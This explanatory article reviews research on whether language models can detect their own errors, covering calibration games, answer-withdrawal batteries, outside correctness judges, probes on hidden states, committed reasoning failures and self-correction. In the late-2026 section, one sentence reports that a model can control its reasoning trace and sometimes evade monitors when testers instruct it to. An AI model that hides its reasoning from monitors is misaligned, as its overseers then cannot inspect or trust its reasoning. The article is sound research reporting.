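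The practical benefit was small. A team that gives each question to whichever player is more likely to know the answer should outscore both players. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases, the team scored substantially lower than its better player would have alone.

Some of this loss came from badly set thresholds. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often, even with a strong teammate. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too often. A faulty threshold is fairly easy to correct, but the signal itself also had faults. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time, though nothing relevant had changed. Models also followed misleading clues.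 Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test and learns, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It doesn't see that answer. To pick a different one, it has to work out what it would have said. Because a change of wording can alter an answer by itself, a control version tells the model only that its response was "lost in transmission". The score is

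(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (100% − change rate in the control)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game scores 40/80, or 0.5.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Some of that change could have come from choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman could test these explanations only on models whose token probabilities were available. On the science questions, the explanations failed to account for the results of four models, and on the factual questions, for those of three of the same four, all made by OpenAI.

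Every model tested this way was most likely to change the answers it had been least certain of at baseline. This makes confident errors harder to catch, because a model told it was wrong is most likely to repeat the answers it was surest of.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery uses a simpler choice, in which the model keeps or withdraws each answer and then bets on it or declines to bet. The battery has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. Cacioli gave it to 20 models from early 2026 and before, for a total of 10,480 trials. The main measure is the withdraw delta, the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores +40 points.

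Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers in the five main areas, although nearly all of those answers were right. Neither pattern helps a user judge a particular answer. Eight models were more selective, with average deltas of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4 points.

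For a yes-or-no signal like this one, AUROC equals one half plus half the delta, so the highest average delta corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. That average combines very different results across areas. Sonnet's delta was 8.3 points on the learning questions and 93.0 on the questions about comparing magnitudes, so a test in one area is very weak evidence of a model's self-knowledge in another.

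Cacioli reports that the rankings by accuracy and by sensitivity are "largely inverted", but with only 20 models, it is safer to conclude that accuracy is almost no help in predicting sensitivity. The correlation between accuracy and average delta across the models was 0.16, whereas an inverted ranking would produce a clearly negative correlation. Some models do fit Cacioli's description. GLM-5 came first for accuracy but ninth for sensitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th for accuracy but second for sensitivity. However, GPT-5.4 nano was near the bottom on both.

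Cacioli also points to a separate study of four small models, whose ranking by sensitivity was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. With four models, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in 24.

The results also call for caution because each model received each question only once, and moving the cut-offs between the groups by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. A model that keeps every answer may have no sense of its errors, or it may have one and not use it for this choice.

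The battery also includes six trick questions about learning. Seventeen of the 20 models answered all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every answer. Six questions are too few to estimate how common such shared, confident errors are, but asking those 17 models for their confidence would have given no warning of any of them.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models better at judging their own answers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which long reasoning traces improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging them. In Cacioli's test battery, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost all of its answers, while Qwen 80B Think, also a reasoning model, kept almost all of its answers.

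### The models of late 2026

Newer models make fewer factual errors, but this doesn't mean they are better at spotting the ones that remain. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a 2025 chart, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's thinking version were incorrect, against 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven main safety points, on subjects such as hacking, jailbreaks and alignment, but gives no figure for calibration or factual error. One of the points is that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, which bears on any plan to look for doubts in the trace.

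Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were right. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance.

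*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) is the most recent comparison of the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. People answered the originals correctly 90.8% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the models' error rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions.

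The researchers sampled six answers to each question and used them to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in four tries, and on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
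| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. Refusals to answer account for a few points of the Claude models' shortfall.

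The middle column helps show which errors repeated sampling could catch. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the comparison, fails 2.2% of single tries and fails four times in a row on 2.1% of questions. So when it gets one of these questions wrong, there is roughly a 95% chance that three more tries will also fail, compared with about 59% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Sampling will reveal disagreement if the wrong answers differ, but if they match, they are confident errors.

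More reasoning helps with some of these failures. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its 16-try score by 42.4 points on maths and symbol puzzles, but by only 3.1 on questions about reading an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and if a model has miscounted the mugs, reasoning longer about the count does little to correct it. In 42 cases, smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which a simple comparison of the two would catch.

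Kelly and colleagues also had a model check whether wrong answers expressed any doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A second judge found the same order but lower rates. The researchers didn't check right answers for doubt, so it's unclear whether the models hedge more when they are wrong. If a model that hedged on 39% of its wrong answers did the same on 39% of its right ones, its hedging wouldn't help distinguish between them.

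The families of questions also test an assumption behind failure records, that a model's results on similar questions predict its result on the next one. Gemini 4 Carbon is right on 95.6% of single tries, so if every try were independent, it would answer correctly on all 16 tries at a family only 49% of the time. If repeated tries at one question tend to fail together but the four questions in a family are independent, the figure rises to 77.4%, close to the actual score of 80.5%. So failing a question is a strong sign that the model will fail the same question again, but only a weak sign that it will fail a close variant.

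Recording failures by broad category would still be somewhat useful, because models fail much more on images than on text. At a finer level, other models' results may be more useful. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants had only 11 failures in total. A model's good record on those three would have suggested that it would get the fourth right too, but other models' failures on the fourth would have been a clear warning.

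## Does a model have inside information about its errors?

A warning that a model is about to be wrong could come from inside or outside the model. One view is that the model's internal state is different before an error, and that the model, or a small program attached to it, can detect the difference. The other is that the signs of an error are in the question and the answer, so an outsider with a record of the model's right and wrong answers could predict its errors just as well. For example, when 15 of 18 models miss the same spatial question, an outsider who had seen the first 14 fail could have predicted the fifteenth failure without looking inside the model. If the second view is correct, a model has no special need to judge itself, and one outside judge could serve many models.

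Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. It also describes how easily a model can appear to have such access. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, but a second model could do so equally well from the same prompt and sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the first model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was apparently judging from the text, as an observer would. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their own choices no better than observers did.

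A fair test therefore has to compare the model with an outsider that has the same evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes two standards. Binder and colleagues ask whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. Song and colleagues more strictly require the model to be more reliable than any outside method that uses no more computation. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a simple classifier given only the numerical codes for the input words did as well as the models.

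### One record for many models

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied this kind of test to errors. A correctness model learns from answers marked right or wrong to estimate the chance that an answer is right. The researchers built theirs by giving language models further training on about 10,000 marked answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, then tested each one on about 3,500 other questions.

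In the first experiment, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict from the question alone whether each of them would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures mean very little on their own because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well. AUROC is more informative, and the researchers also reported it for predictors that saw the answers.

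| Model being judged | AUROC with Llama3-70B as judge | AUROC with Qwen2.5-72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, answer hidden | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answer hidden | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B, answer shown | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answer shown | 0.784 | 0.838 |

Qwen was the better judge in every row, including when it judged Llama. To separate self-knowledge from general skill, we can compare the average score when a model judged itself with the average when it judged the other. With the answers hidden, the averages were 0.755 for self-judgement and 0.743 for judging the other model, which is at most a slight sign of inside information. With the answers shown, the order reversed, to 0.813 and 0.830. Smaller models from the same two families show the same pattern. One likely reason for the reversal is that a model that favoured a wrong answer when writing it will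 often favour it again when judging it, whereas a different model may not.

The researchers also had five small models judge one another's answers without training them to do so. Qwen3-8B was the best judge, but it was least accurate when judging its own answers. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a capable model's answers were harder to judge than a weaker model's.

In the second experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the pooled marked answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, and compared it with eight judges that had each trained on a single model's record. The pooled judge was better for all eight models. Its accuracy on MMLU averaged 82.9%, against 80.7% for the single-model judges, and its AUROC averaged 0.866 against 0.825. Calibration hardly changed, because both kinds of judge already had an ECE below 0.03.

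The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-8B, which judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record and 0.867 after training on seven other models' records as well. The judge trained on the pooled records had eight times as many examples, but training the single-record judges for longer did not close the gap. The pooled judge also did better on Phi-3-mini's answers than a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853), although its training data included none of that model's answers. On Qwen3-32B, which was also absent from the pooled training data, the two kinds of judge did equally well.

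The pooled judge learned less about particular models than the word "record" suggests. When researchers removed the name of the model being judged from a version that otherwise saw only the question and the chosen letter, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the judge's skill seems to be a general ability to tell whether an answer looks right, which includes knowing the subject. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an outside judge, but it only weakly supports the idea that each model needs a history of its own failures.

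The skill also carried over better to other models than to other kinds of question. When tested on trivia, the pooled judge trained on MMLU ranked the answers as well as a judge trained on trivia did (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were much worse (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia record lowered the ECE to 0.031. The AUROC stayed the same, as expected from a correction like the one that turns Model A into Model B.

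A record can also help without training if the system retrieves similar past cases and puts them in the prompt. With five such cases, Qwen3-32B's AUROC for judging Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.833 to 0.862, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.805 to 0.785.

A better judge lets users get answers to more questions at the same level of risk. With errors limited to 5% of Llama3-70B's answers, the pooled judge allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own token probabilities and 10.8% more than a judge trained only on Llama's record.

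### Where the outsider falls short

The judges in that study worked from text, and an internal signal might never appear in it. A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict things from those numbers, such as whether the answer will be right.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the most direct comparison of the two views. They trained a probe on a model's hidden state at the end of a question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained a second probe to make the same prediction from a different model's hidden state. Both probes learned from the same marked answers, so the first probe's only possible advantage was access to the model whose success it was predicting.

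Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that access made little difference. The outside probes did as well for all three models on maths questions and for two of the three on factual questions. But the researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a benefit of access. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a sign that one model would succeed was a good substitute for a sign that the other would.

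To remove this substitute, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The inside probe then had an advantage of about 5% for every model on every factual test, but still had none in maths. This makes sense if the private signal is about memory. Whether a model has stored a particular actor's name depends on its own training, whereas a hard integral is hard for any capable model. The advantage also grew in the deeper layers, which fits the gradual retrieval of a fact.

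Selecting only the disagreements puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If the second model's hidden state contains a sign of its own success, that sign is misleading on every one of these questions. The 5% therefore probably overstates how much inside information would help in ordinary use. The lack of any advantage in maths is strong evidence against inside information there, because the outsider did as well despite the selection.

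Studies of whether models have inside information about their behaviour in general, rather than their errors, have produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict what the model will do, and helps more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. This advantage appeared in every model family tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on facts about their own and each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Even a clear positive result would not show that models have inside information about their errors, since a model could predict its own answer exactly without detecting that the answer is false.

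### Detectors that read internal states

Ashuach and colleagues probed the model before it started reasoning, so they could not have caught a warning sign that appears partway through. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a detector that covers the whole answer. As the model writes, Gnosis collects the hidden states in the final layer and the attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. It compresses both to a fixed size, so checking a long answer takes about as little time as checking a short one, and it estimates the probability that the answer is right. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

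Gnosis also depends on a record of past failures. For each model, the researchers collected two attempts at each of about 14,000 maths problems and one attempt at each of 40,000 trivia questions. A program then checked the attempts against the known answers. For the largest model, collecting the data and training the detector took about 12 hours and $25 of rented computing.

On maths contest problems, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for three small Qwen3 models and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Methods based on token probabilities typically scored in the mid-0.7s. A probe that used only the hidden state at the final answer reached 0.86 on the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis, so the rest of the trace contained useful information. Gnosis was nearly as accurate with only the first 40% of the answer as with all of it. On academic questions, which were not in its training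 data, Gnosis scored lower, at about 0.74 to 0.82.

Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with an outside model trained on the same marked answers, so these results are weaker evidence for inside information than they appear. They mainly compared it with two general-purpose reward models, which score the quality of answers from any source, and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. None of these had been trained on the marked answers, but Gemini still did better than Gnosis on gpt-oss-20B's maths answers, with an AUROC of 0.92.

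A fair comparison would be a classifier trained on the same marked answers but shown only their text. It might do well, because the text also contains clues to errors. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Fail* that failing models tend to write longer traces, and anyone can measure a trace's length from the text alone.

One of the Gnosis experiments comes close to testing whether an outsider can detect a model's errors. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a detector on the smallest Qwen3 model and used it as a reward model for a larger one. Its AUROC in maths was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a detector trained on the larger model itself. If the small model was given the larger one's text, as the term "reward model" implies, then the detector did nearly as well without access to the larger model's internal states. It also wasn't trained on any record of the larger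 model's failures. It did less well when the two models wrote in different styles, such as when only one of them wrote out long reasoning.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, looked for a warning even earlier, before the model begins to reason. They gave four reasoning models problems from several maths contests and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question. They then trained simple linear classifiers on these states to separate the problems a model eventually solved from those it did not, a division they call the "capability boundary". The classifiers were 96.7% to 98.9% accurate.

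Most of this could be knowledge about the questions. The researchers mixed contests of different difficulty and split the problems at random, so a classifier could do well just by recognising which contest a problem resembles. They acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. Their main experiments don't include an outside predictor for comparison, and the maths results in *Masked by Consensus* suggest that another model's hidden state would have worked about as well.

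Zhang and colleagues also counted phrases in the reasoning traces. When expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure", outnumbered expressions of confidence, all four models got the final answer wrong every time. When expressions of confidence predominated, the answer was right between 80.2% and 97.6% of the time, depending on the model. gpt-oss-20B had the lowest rate, with about a fifth of these traces ending in an error. An outsider can also count the phrases if the company running the model shows the trace.

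These signals mostly catch failures in which the model runs out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this happened on 97% to 100% of the problems the models failed. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the limit is not making a confident error, but detecting this early is still useful. Stopping early cut the text generated on failed problems by up to 93.6%, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 3.1 points.

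### Why confident errors stay hidden

The most detailed evidence on what a model learns when it trains on its own record comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without written reasoning. The test questions came from categories excluded from training.

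Before training, the researchers asked the models for a percentage, and its correlation with true accuracy was only 0.04. After training, they used a probe instead, and the correlation was 0.73. The change in method may account for part of the improvement, but the improvement was large for every model and every set of questions.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was measuring. They calculated output consistency from the probabilities the model gave to the M options:

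consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of those probabilities. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. The formula doesn't depend on which option is right, as these cases with four options show.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the other three | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |
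| 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |

The last row is a confident error. Suppose a model's confidence rises and falls with its consistency. Plotted against the probability that the model picks the correct option, its confidence would form a U. It is high on the right, where the model reliably picks the correct answer, lowest near 25%, where the model is guessing, and higher again on the left, where the model reliably picks the same wrong answer. If confidence followed accuracy, the graph would be a straight line.

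Qwen3.5-9B showed this U-shaped pattern on medical questions. Its confidence correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy, but was far too high on many questions that it almost always got wrong. A study that reported only the 0.81 correlation would have missed this overconfidence.

In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The reason seems to be that the arithmetic test questions were more similar to the training questions. In medicine, the models trained on subjects such as surgery and were tested on ophthalmology, while in arithmetic they trained on sums and harder multiplications and were tested on multiplication by a single digit. When the researchers gave medical and science questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence again followed consistency. Across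 38,581 test questions, confidence moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

All the models quickly learned to follow consistency and later learned to follow accuracy. In medicine and science, their ability to follow accuracy never extended beyond the training questions.

Yax and colleagues describe the first ability as first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare the second to third-person metacognition, because the model learns from examples how well it does on certain topics, as an observer would. So both views at the start of this section are partly right. A model does have inside information, but it is about how settled an answer is. An outsider could get the same information by asking the question many times, so the main benefit of reading it internally is that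 it takes less computation. Information about settled answers that are wrong has to come from the record, which helps only with questions much like the recorded ones.

A failure record is most needed for catching confident errors on unfamiliar questions, but training on the record helped least with detecting those errors. Yax and colleagues tested small models on questions that depend more on recall than reasoning, so larger reasoning models may do better.

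A second study, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), suggests that even a probe trained only to recognise right answers may instead measure whether the model endorses them. A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe that responds to endorsement can look like one that responds to truth. To separate the two, Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about maths and film actors, each question eight times. Where a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Truth and endorsement would conflict if, for example, a model gave 197 as the product of 14 and 14 and then endorsed that answer.

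Lu kept only the cases in which the model judged firmly. Let a be the average hidden state for right answers that the model endorsed, b for right answers it rejected, c for wrong answers it endorsed and d for wrong answers it rejected. A common way to find a "truth direction" is to subtract the typical wrong case from the typical right one, a − d. But this difference has two parts:

a − d = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)] + ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

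The first part is the effect of being right, and the second is the effect of being endorsed. Comparing right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed shows which part dominates. A detector of truth should score the rejected right answers higher, but after the early layers, the usual direction mostly scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu also tried a direction calculated only from which answers were right and wrong. When applied from maths to films, or from films to maths, it followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons.

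Lu selected these conflicts, so the study doesn't measure how common they are, but it does show why a high AUROC is not enough. A detector that ranks 90% of wrong answers below every right one, but cannot tell the other 10% from right answers, has an AUROC of 0.95, the same as Gnosis achieved on the smallest Qwen3 model. If that 10% consisted of the confident errors, the detector would miss all of them despite its high AUROC.

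Such errors may leave few traces because models learn from text that contains false claims. A model may absorb a false claim as firmly as a true one, and recalling either could then produce the same internal state. Ashuach and colleagues cite a study by Chi and colleagues that found this when models retrieved incorrect knowledge, and another by Orgad and colleagues in which a model's internal state sometimes encoded the right answer even though its output was wrong. Some errors can therefore be detected from a model's internal state, perhaps those in which the model had the right information but failed to use it. People may face a similar limit. In a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, people's confidence in what they had seen followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

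### When a model commits to a wrong path

Reasoning gives errors more time to become apparent, but it can also hide them. Thoria and colleagues distinguish two ways a reasoning trace goes wrong. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and keeps to it. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and signs of doubt build up until the end.

A model asked for the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, without putting the first one back, might multiply 4/52 by 4/52. This first step is wrong because after one ace is drawn, only three are left among 51 cards. The model calculates the probabilities of later tokens from everything it has already written, including the mistake. Simplifying the product to 1/169 is then routine, so the later text shows little sign of doubt.

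This also explains how reading more of a trace can make an error harder to detect. Suppose wrong traces have 0.10 bits more entropy per token than right ones over the first 400 tokens, and no more after that. Averaged over those 400 tokens, the gap is 0.10 bits. Averaged over 2,000 tokens, it shrinks to 0.02, and ordinary variation could hide it.

Thoria and colleagues looked for this pattern by calculating several measures of uncertainty from the token probabilities, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They calculated these for the first 128 tokens of each trace, for longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and for the whole trace. At each length, they tested how well a simple classifier could use the measures to pick out the traces that would fail. They call the length at which the classifier did best the commitment point, but only if it did better there than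 on the whole trace.

In 14 of the 23 combinations of model and question set they studied, some opening section of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace, which fits committed failure. The other nine fitted persistent uncertainty. Neither pattern was confined to one model family or subject. On graduate-level science questions, for example, GPT-4o showed weak signs of committed failure, while the largest Qwen model showed persistent uncertainty.

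The evidence for committed failure is weaker than it first appears. The researchers report that the early section was better in all 14 committed cases, but they had used that same comparison to decide which cases were committed, so the result was nearly guaranteed. They also chose the best of several lengths, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. Even so, the advantage averaged only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 cases it was too small to rule out chance. The labels also describe how a model tends to fail across a set of questions, so a user cannot use them to tell whether a particular answer is a committed failure.

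The distinction still matters for deciding when to sample again, because new attempts can reveal indecision but may only repeat a committed failure. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each graduate-level science question from three models. Agreement among the answers predicted failure far better than uncertainty within a single trace, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 on the same scale. Combining the two measures raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but there were so few failures that these gains could be due to chance. Gemma4-31B, the model in the test that showed committed failure, still had a wrong majority answer on 20 of 196 questions.

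## Can a model find its errors by rereading its own work?

Once a model has committed to a wrong line of reasoning, the rest of its trace and a fresh set of samples may both show no sign of the error. Rereading might reveal it, because the model can then examine the whole answer, including a conclusion that may not fit the question. Researchers call it self-correction when a model revises its answer this way without new outside information.

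Self-correction takes three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. In the card problem, the model would have to detect that its answer of 1/169 is wrong, trace the mistake to the second 4/52, and replace it with 3/51 to get 1/221.

A model that notices badly will also revise answers that were right. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, g the share of wrong answers that rereading fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

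change in accuracy = (1 − a)·g − a·s

Suppose rereading fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 1.5. At 90%, the share of wrong answers fixed must be nine times the share of right answers spoiled to keep accuracy from falling.

### Where the early gains came from

Several groups reported in 2023 that self-correction made models much more accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The experimenters checked the model's answer after each round and stopped as soon as it was correct. The model therefore never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, which sets s to zero.

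Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. In each round, they asked the model to review its answer and then answer again using the review.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
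| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. Each everyday-knowledge question has five options, so a program that crossed off each wrong answer and guessed among the rest would fix, on average, half of the errors in two rounds. It would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% without reading the questions.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The results were much worse on the multiple-choice questions, probably because the wrong options were plausible and the request to look for problems pushed the model towards one of them. GPT-4's loss in maths is less certain because it amounts to only 13 of 200 questions.

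Two further comparisons explain other early successes. In one popular method, copies of a model debate each other. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on school maths, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the request for a revision described the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

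These models are long out of date, but the lesson about how to test self-correction still holds. A test has to include right answers that the model might change to wrong ones, and it has to compare rereading with other uses of the same amount of computation.

### Locating the error

*Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes a Google study that tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. The researchers collected reasoning traces for five tasks, choosing mostly traces that ended in a wrong answer, and people marked the first logical mistake in each trace, if there was one. The mistakes were simple enough that labellers without special expertise almost always agreed. But when the best GPT model of the time was asked whether each trace contained a mistake and where the first one was, it got only 52.9% of the traces right.

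The researchers then gave models the location of the error. The program discarded the faulty step, sampled eight replacements, chose one that differed from the original and let the model continue from there. This corrected more wrong answers than it introduced. Backtracking to a random step corrected fewer wrong answers and introduced more.

The second result is weaker evidence than it seems that models can repair their reasoning. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct opening takes no more skill than solving the original problem. The difficult part is finding the error, and whoever tells the model where it is has already done that.

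Researchers tried to make errors easier to locate by having the model write one self-contained, numbered step at a time. When told that its answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and the program generated a new continuation from the step before it. Across eight open models and six sets of questions, this produced a gain of 15% to 31%, and it fixed about a third more wrong answers than the same procedure did on ordinary running text. Larger models located their errors more precisely. In these tests, an outside judge again decided which answers needed fixing. When the models had to decide for themselves, the method matched or beat others that rewrite the whole answer.

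Early mistakes are especially hard to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that searches a coding agent's record of actions for the decisive error. It found 54% to 57% of the errors in the middle of a record but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. It often chose a later step, where the consequences of a bad plan first became visible. Anyone rereading a committed failure would have similar difficulty tracing it to the original mistake.

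The three abilities also vary independently. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older chat models on their own wrong answers to school maths problems.

| Model | Wrong answers it called wrong | Fixed when asked to check | Fixed with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

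Claude 3 Haiku recognised few of its errors but fixed as many as GPT-3.5 did, perhaps by solving the problems again without first deciding that its answers were wrong. Li tested only wrong answers, so GPT-3.5 may have recognised 81.5% of its errors just because it tends to call answers wrong. The study also reports that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 of its 30 errors with the hints and only 5 without them. Thirty errors are too few to show whether hints help or hurt that model, or to firmly support Li's suggestion that stronger models' errors are harder to fix.

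A model may fail to fix an error even after learning where it is. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small open models solved fewer than 40% of problems when given the error's location. But inserting an expression of uncertainty into the same models' traces steered them away from wrong paths, which suggests that their main weakness was failing to notice the error while reasoning.

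### The same mistake under another name

A model might overlook an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by planting the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, the reply might already contain the answer "3" to 1 + 1. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message must have the knowledge to recognise it.

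Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share fixed when the error is the model's) / (share fixed when it is the user's)

A model that fixes 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot of 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial sums to real mistakes taken from other models' maths solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

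Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui thinks ordinary chatbots have this blind spot because they learn from polished answers in which nobody corrects a mistake. In the training sets Tsui examined for such models, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contained 30 such words in one large set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Further training on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

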